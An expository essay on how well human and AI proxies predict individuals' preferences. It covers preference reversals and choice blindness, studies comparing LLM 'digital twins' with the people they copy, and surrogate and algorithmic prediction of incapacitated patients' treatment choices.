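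Unlike a random lapse, a reversal mostly goes in one direction, and asking again in the same way won't remove it. At a foundation, an officer's answers may imply one ranking when the form asks which of two groups to fund, and another when it asks how much money each group deserves. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* points out that anyone who allocates resources using other people's stated preferences has to work out which ranking is relevant to the task. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* treats reversals in moral judgment as plain errors, since one treatment can't be both more and less ethical than another. That is a good reason to think one of the two answers is wrong, but it doesn't tell us which.

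Rewording a moral question can also have a large effect on people's answers. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) used five pairs of questions that presented the same trade-off in two ways, for example as a choice and as a rating. People took the same stance on both only 33 per cent of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the kidney figures, because many of the questions had four options and people answered differently worded questions on different occasions. Some people may also have seen a real difference between the two versions.

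Even the position of the options can affect what people choose. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, though none of them mentioned position as a reason. Both kidney experiments shuffled the layout each time, so some of the instability in people's answers may come from the layout rather than the passage of time.

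In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap what a person chose for what they rejected. The textbook chapter *Thinking and Intelligence* describes the original study, in which 120 students chose which of two faces they found more attractive and then explained their choice. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. The students spotted only 13 per cent of the swaps at once and mentioned about another 10 per cent afterwards. In the remaining cases, they gave reasons for choosing a face they had turned down.

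Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people notice when their moral opinions are reversed. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park how far they agreed with statements such as that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements, so that "forbidden" became "permitted" while the person's rating stayed the same. When asked to read out and explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed opinion, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said. People with extreme ratings noticed more often, but still missed about a third of the reversals.

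Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with 50 people who compared chatbot replies, and 91 per cent of the swaps went unreported. The reasons people gave for the swapped replies were no different in length or timing from their reasons for real choices. If the same is true of the officer's notes, a reader can't tell from their fluency whether the reasons in them led to the decision or the officer thought of them afterwards.

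But people may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 64 people in two computer experiments. After the researchers explained the trick, they asked people to pick out the swapped trials from memory. With colour photographs of varied scenes, people correctly identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had not reported at the time. With black-and-white faces, they identified only 29 per cent, which brought the figure across both experiments to about 65 per cent. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures whether or not they said anything, which suggests surprise. Some had thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others that the swaps were part of the experiment.

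Some of these later identifications may be guesses, and a swap on a screen is easier to question than a card trick. Still, the results suggest that an unreported swap doesn't always mean the person had no preference. The same paper reviews studies in which people noticed most swaps when the subject was familiar or mattered to them. For example, children choosing between chocolate brands they knew caught about 85 per cent of swaps. An officer who has just refused a fraudulent budget would presumably notice if the file said "full grant". A swap is more likely to go unnoticed when two applicants are both sound and about equally good, and people in the kidney experiments also changed their answers most when the choice was close.

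### A slip or a change of mind

The measure of response instability ignores the order of a person's answers. Suppose one person chooses the first patient in five sessions and the second in the next five, while another switches between them at random and also chooses each five times. Both have an instability of 50 per cent, but the first person has probably changed their mind. A model trained on that person's latest answers would predict their next ones well, but no model would predict the other person's answers better than chance.

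In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas that involved sacrificing one person to save five, then asked them again about a week later in the same order. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not". On average, 14 per cent of people switched sides on a given dilemma, although 46 per cent never switched on any of them. To separate slips from changes of mind, the researchers repeated the questions a week after that, and 241 of the original group answered.

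If people who switch sides between the first two rounds have changed their minds for good, none of them should switch again in the third. If they have a fixed view and sometimes slip at random, half of them should switch again, because the slip is as likely to have been the first answer as the second. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that the odds of switching on a dilemma were almost five times higher for people who had already switched on it than for those who had not. Only about a fifth of the switches came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas.

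This is good evidence that most of the switches were not lasting changes of mind. It is weaker evidence that they were errors, since someone torn between two answers will also go back and forth. The dilemmas were also far-fetched, and people may have taken them less seriously than real decisions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases where a person gave different scores to identical chatbot replies. It attributes about a third of these cases to preferences formed during the rating, and only one to a genuine but unstable preference. But there were only a few dozen cases, and sorting them required judgment.

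Keswani and colleagues accept that their data can't show why any one person's answers changed. If people came to rely on a single fact because they were tired, a proxy should follow their earlier, more careful answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. Boerstler and colleagues also suggest that someone who finds two patients equally deserving may pick either without being inconsistent. A proxy could copy this by choosing at random, but the choice would still matter to the patients.

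Both kidney experiments used hypothetical cases and participants with no medical responsibility, so doctors' answers might be either more or less stable. The experiments also lasted only days or weeks, and people can change much more over years.

A foundation could learn more than these experiments showed by asking the officer to explain any answer that changed. Suppose the officer sees the repair workshop's application again and this time gives half. "I misread the budget" would suggest a slip, and "I have stopped refusing new groups" a change of policy. Given the evidence on choice blindness, the foundation should trust such explanations most where it can check them. It can compare the first with the two-year budget, which is still in the file, and the second with the officer's decisions about other new groups, where a new policy should also show up.

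## Language-model copies of individual people

The kidney researchers fitted each person's model to one kind of choice, between two patients described by a few facts. A digital twin has a wider task, because its makers ask it questions that may have little to do with the person's record. Several large studies now compare twins' answers with those of the people they copy.

### How researchers make a twin

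The most detailed method comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study they revised in November 2026 using a newer model. They had 1,052 American adults each talk for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked 99 scripted questions, starting with the person's life story, and improvised follow-ups. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the core of the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances), filled in a personality questionnaire, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

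The twin is only a prompt that tells the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to answer as one specific person. It contains that person's interview transcript and survey answers, followed by up to four new questions. The researchers first removed the answers to those questions from this material. They also dropped 27 survey questions from the test because the interviewer had asked almost the same ones, leaving 150 questions. At list prices, putting all the study's questions to one twin cost less than $2.

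Sometimes the model only has to find the answer in the transcript. For example, a participant who tells the interviewer that they are too ill to work has also answered a survey question about whether they have a job. At other times the model has to infer the answer. Someone who has been on disability for 17 years presumably has no supervisor at work, and someone's description of themselves as very liberal suggests a view on the death penalty. By the same model's labelling, the interviews stated or implied the answers to 70 per cent of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24 per cent of those about social and moral attitudes. A life story is therefore least helpful for questions about attitudes, which are the closest to a foundation officer's judgments.

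### How close the twins come

Twins built only from demographic facts (age, sex, race, party and political outlook) gave the same survey answer as the person 60.4 per cent of the time. Twins built from the interview and the surveys gave the same answer 72.8 per cent of the time. People repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time.

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives the twins a normalised accuracy of 92 per cent, but the same division also raises the scores of much cruder methods. A rule that gives everyone the sample's most common answer to each question is right 59.3 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 75 per cent, even though it contains no information about any particular person.

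A more informative measure starts from the commonest-answer rule and asks how much of the distance to self-agreement a twin covers:

share of the gap closed = (72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 ÷ 20.2 ≈ 0.67

The table applies both measures to the main methods in the study.

| Method | Correct answers | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
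| Twin from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin from the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' records and answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

(Self-agreement is not an upper limit, as the kidney calculation showed, so a very good twin could close more than the whole gap.)

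The often-quoted figure of 85 per cent comes from the earlier version of the study and describes twins based on interviews and run on the older model GPT-4o. It is also a normalised accuracy, not the share of answers the twins got right. On the revised set of questions, twins of this kind are right 65.6 per cent of the time.

The newer model raised the accuracy of the fullest twins from 68.3 to 72.8 per cent, and that of the demographic twins by almost as much, from 56.2 to 60.4 per cent. The personal record added about 12 percentage points with either model. Most of the improvement therefore came from better guesses about people in general or about demographic groups, rather than from better use of what each person had said.

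More interview material also brought diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, the accuracy of the interview twins fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The interview and the surveys each gave about 69 per cent accuracy alone, but they contributed partly different information. Interviews helped more with facts and self-descriptions, and survey answers with attitudes.

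Decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, did as well as the fullest twins. They were trained on about 840 other participants' answers to the same question and were right 72.6 per cent of the time. The twins needed no such training data, which would be an advantage at a foundation, where hundreds of other people have rarely decided the same application.

Average accuracy also hides differences between topics. On social and moral attitudes, the fullest twins matched 69 per cent of people's answers, while people matched their own answers 79 per cent of the time. The formula that the kidney researchers used for model stability corrects for chance agreement. By that formula, the twins scored 0.40 and the people 0.62. On facts and behaviour the scores were closer, at 0.49 and 0.63.

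### Choices with money at stake

The five games came closest to real decisions. In one, participants had $5 and chose how much to give to another participant. In another, each member of a group of four had $4 to keep or put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and shared equally. The participants knew that their choices in one of the games would determine a bonus.

Here the personal record did not make the twins more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the demographic twins' choices differed from the person's by 0.27 on average, and the choices of the twins with the fullest record differed by 0.29. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

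The twins were also poor at predicting who would be more generous or cooperative than others. Within each game, the correlation between the fullest twins' choices and people's choices averaged 0.11, compared with 0.44 between people's own choices on the two occasions. One reason is that no transcript included how the person would play, and the model found a basis for inferring it in only about 5 per cent of cases. The twins also stayed close to the model's default, which was to put half of its money into the common pot when it had no information about anyone. The fullest twins put in 56 per cent on average, and people put in 74 per cent.

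Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is involved. That is plausible, though choices in these games were also hard to predict because participants made exactly the same choice only about half the time. Still, the result is a reason for caution when building a proxy from what a person has said, since an officer may sincerely say in an interview that they are committed to risky projects and then refuse most of them.

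### Steadier than the person

When the researchers ran 200 of the most detailed twins a second time, the twins repeated 95 per cent of their survey answers, while the people they were modelled on repeated 80 per cent. In the money games, the twins repeated 87 per cent of their choices and the people 53 per cent.

A proxy meant to follow someone's settled way of deciding should be more consistent than the person, since it should leave out their lapses, but it can also be consistently wrong. The published scores put bounds on how often the twins matched people's stable answers. Out of every 100 questions, the twins matched 72.8 of people's first answers and 70.7 of their second answers, or 143.5 matches in all. People changed their answers on 20.5 questions, where a twin's single answer could match at most one of the two, so these questions account for between 0 and 20.5 matches. The other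 79.5 questions each count twice, so they account for between 123 and 143.5 matches out of a possible 159. The twins therefore matched between 77 and 90 per cent of the answers that people gave both times. They missed at least about a tenth of these answers, and people's lapses can hardly explain those misses, because people gave the same answer twice.

Twins this steady also don't reproduce the mixture of responses that Brunet thinks a copy should match. Park and colleagues did find that the model could give well-calibrated probabilities when asked, so options it rated at 70 per cent, for example, were the person's answer about 70 per cent of the time. But such a probability mostly reflects the model's uncertainty about the person. The model could still give a 70 per cent forecast for an officer who always halves a certain kind of grant if the record contains few such decisions.

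The twins' opinions also followed their general political outlook more closely than people's did. Across 92 questions on political and social issues, the average correlation between answers and general political outlook was 0.26 for people and 0.38 for the fullest twins. A twin of a left-leaning officer who distrusts one popular left-wing cause may therefore not reproduce that distrust. This resembles preference purification, except that nobody has argued that the distrust was a mistake.

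Three members of the team have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, although they had designed the study and collected the data before then.

### The Columbia mega-study

A wider range of tests gave a much less favourable result. The tests used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions about their circumstances, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. In a first test on questions held out from that survey, twins had an accuracy of about 72 per cent and a normalised accuracy of 88 per cent, but the test did not compare them with simpler twins built from demographic facts.

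In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared people's answers with those of their digital twins, built with GPT-4.1. The 23 researchers, most of them at Columbia University, designed 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news article or accept an algorithm's hiring decisions. They invited the original participants back, and 1,784 took part in at least one study. The twins answered the same questions.

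The researchers scored each answer by its distance from the person's:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the answers ÷ length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome, to see whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

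| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Twin from 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Twin from the full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Language-model copies built from the full record of more than 500 answers were not measurably more accurate than copies built from 14 demographic facts. The full record did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

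Accuracy and correlation can diverge because accuracy measures how close each twin's answer is to the person's own, while correlation measures how well the twins capture differences between people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, so each is one point out. Twins built from full records might answer 3 and 5, which are also one point out but correctly show who feels less in control. In one of the studies, the full record raised the correlation on this question from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

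A company that wants to know which customers are more likely to buy something needs a high correlation between the copies' answers and the customers' own. A proxy has to give one person's actual answer, so the distance between its answer and that person's matters more. If a twin of the grant officer scores every application one point too high, it may rank the officer correctly among other officers and still approve grants that the officer would have refused.

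Peng and colleagues also identified five ways the twins distorted people's answers. Park and colleagues later ran similar checks on their own twins and got better results on most of the checks.

| Distortion | Peng and colleagues | Park and colleagues, fullest twins |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Closer to the model's default answers than to the person's (average distance 0.175 against 0.252) | Matched the person 73% of the time and the default 64% |
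| Stereotyping | Closer to demographic twins than to the person (0.132 against 0.252) | Matched the person 73% of the time and demographic twins 69% |
| Uneven accuracy between groups | More accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate | Gaps by income, education and politics no larger than those in people's own self-agreement |
| Ideological bias | More trusting of people and more favourable to technology | Almost no shift to the left or right, but slightly more trusting of people |
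| Too much rationality | Near-perfect knowledge and more textbook reasoning | No improvement over demographic twins in the money games |

Some of the errors came from the model's training data. People tend to stick with the default option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic published experiment but did not show it in a new experiment on the same effect. Reproducing a famous result is therefore weak evidence that a twin would behave like the person in a new situation.

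### Why the two projects differ

The teams disagree partly because they calculated correlations differently. For personality and the money games, Park and colleagues calculated their main correlations across each person's several scores. A twin does well on this measure if it reproduces the pattern of which scores tend to be high for everyone. For the money games, the fullest twins' correlation is 0.45 by this method but 0.11 when calculated across people within each game, as Peng and colleagues would do it.

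The accuracy scores aren't comparable either. Park and colleagues counted a survey answer as right only if it matched exactly, so random guessing scored 35 per cent. The mega-study gave partial credit for near misses, so random guessing scored 0.629 and a good twin had less room to improve on it.

These differences in scoring do not fully explain why the personal record clearly improved the survey answers in one project but hardly affected accuracy in the other. The most likely further reason is that the questions in the mega-study were less like the record. When a twin had to predict whether the person thought sex before marriage was wrong, its record could include the person's view of sex between teenagers, but Twin-2K-500 contains nothing as close to a question about a new hiring algorithm.

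Kinzinger and Hartmann tested German twins mostly on facts about people's circumstances, and the results fit this explanation. The twins' highest correlation across people was 0.59, about three times the mega-study's average, even though they were built from a household survey that was not designed for making twins. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation but left accuracy unchanged, which is another case where the two measures did not move together.

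Newer models have not removed the difference so far. Peng and colleagues repeated their tests with several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1, with its random variation turned off, still gave the best overall results, with a correlation of only 0.23. They did not test Claude Opus 5.5, so the strongest recent models might do better on the same studies.

### Right about the average, wrong about the person

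Twins can also reproduce the result of an experiment without predicting what individual participants did. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers could question fewer people by using twins and get equally precise results. They call this statistical substitutability, and it requires twins to predict who will give a higher or lower answer than others who saw the same version of a question.

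Researchers reanalysed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. In one, on how the framing of a problem affects people's choices, the effect was fairly similar among people (0.76 standard deviations) and their language-model twins (0.94). But once the researchers removed the average for each version of the question, the correlation between individual people and their twins was 0.003, so shuffling the twins among the participants would have made almost no difference.

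The correlation matters because its square is the largest share of the statistical uncertainty, measured as variance, that the twins' answers can remove:

largest possible reduction in variance = (correlation between people and their twins)²

The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028, which allows a reduction in variance of less than 0.1 per cent. The highest was 0.26, which allows a reduction of about 7 per cent, roughly equivalent to recruiting 7 per cent more people. Even in that experiment, the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong.

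A person's answer to a single puzzle of this kind depends partly on chance, so even a perfect model of how that person usually decides might correlate only modestly with the answer. The released twins also used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Wang and colleagues therefore tried six models, including GPT-5.4, and added a test that should have favoured the twins, in which Democrats and Republicans estimated how the other party saw them. Newer models and richer information about people improved some results but did not reliably reduce how many people researchers would need to question.

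At a foundation, a twin could therefore approve the right proportion of grants but choose the wrong applicants, and an auditor who compared only the yearly totals would not notice.

### Twins made from ordinary writing

Few people have given a two-hour interview so that a model could copy them, but many have left years of messages and posts. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models people's Facebook posts and had the models answer a 60-question personality test as each person. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than with no text, and longer extracts did not steadily reduce the errors. The models did best with people whose traits were near the average, and often gave middling answers for people with very high or low scores.

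GPT-4 could answer in character fairly consistently when Di Cursi and colleagues gave it the person's trait scores, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in inferring the traits from the posts. The models were old by late 2026, and stronger ones may infer more from the same text. But Facebook posts omit much that an interviewer would ask about. An officer's emails might likewise contain hundreds of polite refusals and very little about why the officer cares about careful groups.

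A philosopher's books are a much better record, since they state the author's views and argue for them at length. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, the model answered each one four times, and readers tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. Experts on his work succeeded 51 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 20 per cent, and the researchers had expected 80 per cent. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

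This was an impressive result for a model that is now very old, but it measured only how well the answers passed for Dennett's. Two answers can both sound like Dennett and still contradict each other. Testing whether the model had captured his judgment would require comparing its positions with his, preferably on subjects he had never written about.

### From questionnaires to decisions

Nearly all of these studies measure answers to questionnaires. The participants chose from options that someone else had written, usually within seconds, and in most cases the answer had no consequences. Even in the money games, the bonus was at most $10. The officer, by contrast, reads a long file, can call the applicant, and decides whether a workshop gets 40,000 euros.

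Where researchers have tested judgments of particular cases, the results are less encouraging than those for survey attitudes. He and colleagues' models, for example, did not reliably beat the rule of giving each annotator's commonest answer, and judging chatbot replies is only a modest step towards a real decision. (Models that predict patients' treatment choices concern much weightier decisions.)

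The tests also don't show whether people would still endorse their answers after hearing a good objection. To find out, researchers could give a participant and their twin the same argument, like the one the colleague gave the officer about audits, and see whether both changed their minds. The twin might change its answer whenever the argument was well written, and the person only when it was sound, even if the two had agreed on every question in the original survey.

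## Predicting what incapacitated patients would choose

Hospitals often have to act for patients they can't ask, whereas a foundation that doubts its model can return the application to the officer. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked the capacity to decide for themselves when an important decision was due. A surrogate, usually a close relative, then decides for them.

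In much of the world, surrogates are supposed to use substituted judgment, which means making the decision the patient would have made if able. A daughter deciding whether her comatose father should have dialysis has to ask what he would have chosen, even if she would choose differently for herself. If he left instructions that cover the case, she should follow them. If he didn't, she has to work out his likely choice from his values, his past decisions and things he said. Only if nobody knows any of these things should she decide by his best interests, meaning what would benefit him most. Surrogates are therefore human proxies, and researchers have tested them much as they have tested digital twins.

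### How well surrogates predict

Researchers test surrogates' predictions using hypothetical scenarios and patients who can still answer for themselves. In a typical scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks the patient is unlikely to wake up. The patient says whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer.

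*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' choices, covering 2,595 patient–surrogate pairs, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed, and in several studies doctors were less accurate than either group.

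As with digital twins, this figure needs a baseline. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 pairs, used four acute stroke scenarios involving tPA, a drug that dissolves clots, and several alternatives. The table compares the surrogates with a rule that predicts the most common answer for every patient.

| Choice offered to the patient | Surrogates right | Commonest answer right |
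|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot removal or tPA | 87% | 90.5% |
| A standard clinical trial or tPA | 74% | 78.5% |
| An adaptive trial, which changes as results come in, or tPA | 49% | 58% |

The surrogates were right 76.5 per cent of the time overall, but the rule would have beaten them in every scenario. With the kidney researchers' correction for chance agreement, the surrogates' scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. They did especially badly with patients who made unusual choices. Five of the 200 patients would have refused tPA in the first scenario, and the surrogates identified one of them. Nineteen wanted the clot removed in the second, and the surrogates identified two. There is little sign here that knowing the patient helped, although the comparison is a little unfair to the surrogates because the rule has the most common answer built in and few families will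 ever have talked about clinical trials for strokes.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews research on surrogates' predictions for people with dementia or similar conditions, and finds that agreement ranged from 33 to 100 per cent across studies, with a median of 71. The evidence is also mixed on whether talking beforehand helps. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew* reports that such conversations mostly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. But in one study in the dementia review, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In another, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher predicted better than those who had not. A recent, focused conversation may help more than a general habit of talking about death.

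None of these figures measures how often real decisions match what patients would have chosen. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that grief and stress make surrogates less accurate at the bedside than in a study. Some surrogates don't try to predict. When researchers interviewed 26 experienced surrogates for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five said they had decided based on the patient's best interests instead.

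### Predictions from other people's answers

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested whether a simple rule could predict patients' choices as well as a relative. Polls suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it gives them even a small chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. The rule therefore predicted that a patient would accept treatment if the chance of reaching such a state was at least 1 per cent. It used no information about the patient except their prognosis, and was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, against 78.4 per cent for surrogates in the same scenarios. Both figures are above 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier than the others in the review. Many scenarios described the patient's chances only in words such as "unlikely", so the researchers had to decide how the rule would treat them.

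A patient preference predictor is a model that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a full proposal for one in 2014. They wanted to survey many people about their circumstances, attitudes and experiences, and about which treatments they would want in various situations. A doctor could then enter an incapacitated patient's details and see what similar people had said. For example, the predictor might show that 90 per cent of well-educated men over 50 from the patient's community would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease.

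Funer and Hempeler explain that Rid and Wendler described three ways to use the prediction. Doctors and surrogates could simply discuss it. They could treat it as a weak default and follow it unless the surrogate objects. Or they could treat it as a strong default, which comes close to making it the decision, and follow it unless there is a compelling reason to think that it contradicts the patient's values.

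Critics object that group statistics are the wrong basis for treating an individual. On the strictest version of this view, a decision made for someone should draw only on reasons, values and evidence that the person would have considered. That would usually exclude a statistic such as how often men with doctorates refuse antibiotics, because few of those men would base their own choice on it.

This objection confuses the reason for a treatment decision with the evidence about what someone wants. The reason to withhold the antibiotics would be that the patient would probably have refused them, and his education is evidence of that. The objection is stronger when it is about who bears the errors. In one national survey, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule based on that answer is wrong about the other quarter every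 time, and if the survey records nothing that sets these people apart, such as their religion, a larger sample won't help them. In the stroke study, surrogates mostly failed to recognise such patients too.

### Predictions from the patient's own record

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, try to answer the objection with a digital twin. In their opening case, S is a 26-year-old woman who has been in a persistent vegetative state since her heart stopped six months ago. Her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population model might predict that most young women would refuse it. Earp and colleagues propose fine-tuning a language model on S's emails, posts, health records and questionnaire answers, and this model might instead predict that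 she would want it. Its developers could give medically relevant text more weight by training on it more times. Ideally, the model would also estimate how sure S would have been.

This system was only an idea in 2024, but Starke and colleagues have since tested simpler models in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing and tried to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and the third added more about the person's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models did better than the participants' partners.

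The comparison with partners is the most useful part of this result because it concerns the same people and the same question. Comparing the 70.6 per cent with the earlier review's 68 per cent is much less informative because the scenarios differed. If the answers were very one-sided, always predicting the most common one might be about as accurate. Even the demographic model beat the partners, so outperforming them doesn't show that a model's accuracy comes from a personal record.

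Tests of language models have been more limited. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted a patient's choices between treatments with 70.5 per cent accuracy after seeing a sample of the patient's other choices. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample questions to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, an earlier report on GPT-4, describes a test of this kind on 50 synthetic patients generated from real choices about cancer care. Each patient answered 48 questions, choosing between two treatments that differed in expected survival, long-term survival, health limitations and cost.

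Synthetic patients are easier to predict when they all want much the same thing. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that the earlier accuracy of about 70 per cent came from data in which patients had similar preferences, and that it was unclear whether the models could capture differences between patients. S's family needs a model that can capture those differences, because they already know what most young women would choose.

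In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics, the proposal's supporters say they expect fine-tuning on individual data to raise accuracy, possibly by a lot. They cite the interview twins of Park and colleagues, but the figure they quote, about 85 per cent, is a normalised accuracy. Peng and colleagues also found that a long personal record improved accuracy only a little. A record that deals directly with illness and treatment might well do better, but general evidence about digital twins gives little reason to expect a large gain from S's emails.

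A predictor that uses personal data still relies on group statistics. Earp and colleagues suggested in 2024 that with enough information about S, her resemblance to other people would no longer matter, but this can't be quite right. Suppose S once wrote that she would hate to be a burden. To infer her view on tube feeding from that sentence, a model has to rely on what people who write such things usually want. A relative does the same, using a general understanding of people. S's own words are better evidence than her age and sex, but a model or a relative still has to interpret them.

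### Why nobody can check the answer

Suppose a model predicts that S would refuse tube feeding. She will die if the doctors stop it, and then nobody can ask her whether the prediction was right. The same is true if they continue and she never regains capacity. The patient's own answer is unavailable in exactly the cases where the family needs a proxy.

Researchers could ask recovered patients what they would have wanted, but Earp and colleagues argue in their 2026 reply that the answers may differ from what the patients would have said before falling ill, because the illness or its treatment may have changed them. Recovered patients also know how things turned out. Someone who would have refused a treatment with a 5 per cent chance of success may be delighted to have received it once it has worked.

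Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, separate two questions that are easy to confuse here. One is what the patient would have decided at the time, which is what substituted judgment asks. The other is whether the patient is later glad of what was done. Follow-up interviews mostly answer the second. (How much weight a later self's view deserves is a separate issue.)

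Recovered patients are also a biased sample. Suppose doctors follow a predictor for 200 patients. They treat the 100 predicted to want treatment and stop treating the 100 predicted to refuse it. Some of the first group recover and can say whether they are glad they were treated, but nearly all of the second group die. If 20 of them would have wanted to live, no follow-up study will reveal this. A predictor that recommends stopping treatment far too often could therefore have an excellent record among survivors.

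Earp and colleagues accept that no method removes the problem, and propose comparing methods. Researchers can put the same scenarios to people who still have capacity and see whether relatives or models predict their answers better. They can also study patients who are about to lose capacity, predicting their choices from earlier data and checking the predictions against what the patients say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. This is a reasonable way to choose between imperfect proxies, because a family has to rely on something, and a method that predicts stated preferences badly is unlikely to predict real ones well.

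But these tests measure how well a proxy predicts answers to hypothetical questions. People may choose differently when they are actually ill, and on a survey they may give the answer that sounds most admirable. A model trained and tested on survey answers can learn to reproduce whatever is unrealistic about them. But a wife who has seen her husband bear a serious illness may predict that he would accept more treatment than he says on a form, and the test will count her prediction as wrong. Wilkinson and colleagues warn of a similar circularity if researchers use people's unreliable forecasts of their own preferences both to build a predictor and to check it.

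People's own answers also vary, as the kidney experiments showed, so even an ideal proxy would score below 100 per cent. Earp and colleagues mention that surrogates may already predict about as well as anyone can. But Starke and colleagues' models predicted better than the partners did, which is evidence against this, at least for resuscitation.

Rzepiński and colleagues argue that accuracy is not enough. They say a decision based on a patient's reconstructed personality should be certain to match the patient's preferences, and statistical inference can't provide that certainty. Earp and colleagues reply that no surrogate could meet this standard, and perhaps the patient couldn't either. That is a good reply to the demand for certainty, but a family still needs to know how far to trust a prediction. A language model may sound equally confident whether it has strong evidence or none.

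### Whether the model adds anything to the record

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that personalised predictors (P4s) would be a bad idea even if they were accurate. Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed.

Suppose that a month before the crash, Alice wrote to a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A model trained on her messages predicts that she would refuse life support. The prediction is right but unnecessary, because her family could read the message. They would also learn more from the message than from the model, because they could see that Alice wrote it recently, to someone she trusted, in a long and serious conversation. Fine-tuning discards that context,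 and nobody can reliably trace the model's answer back to the message.

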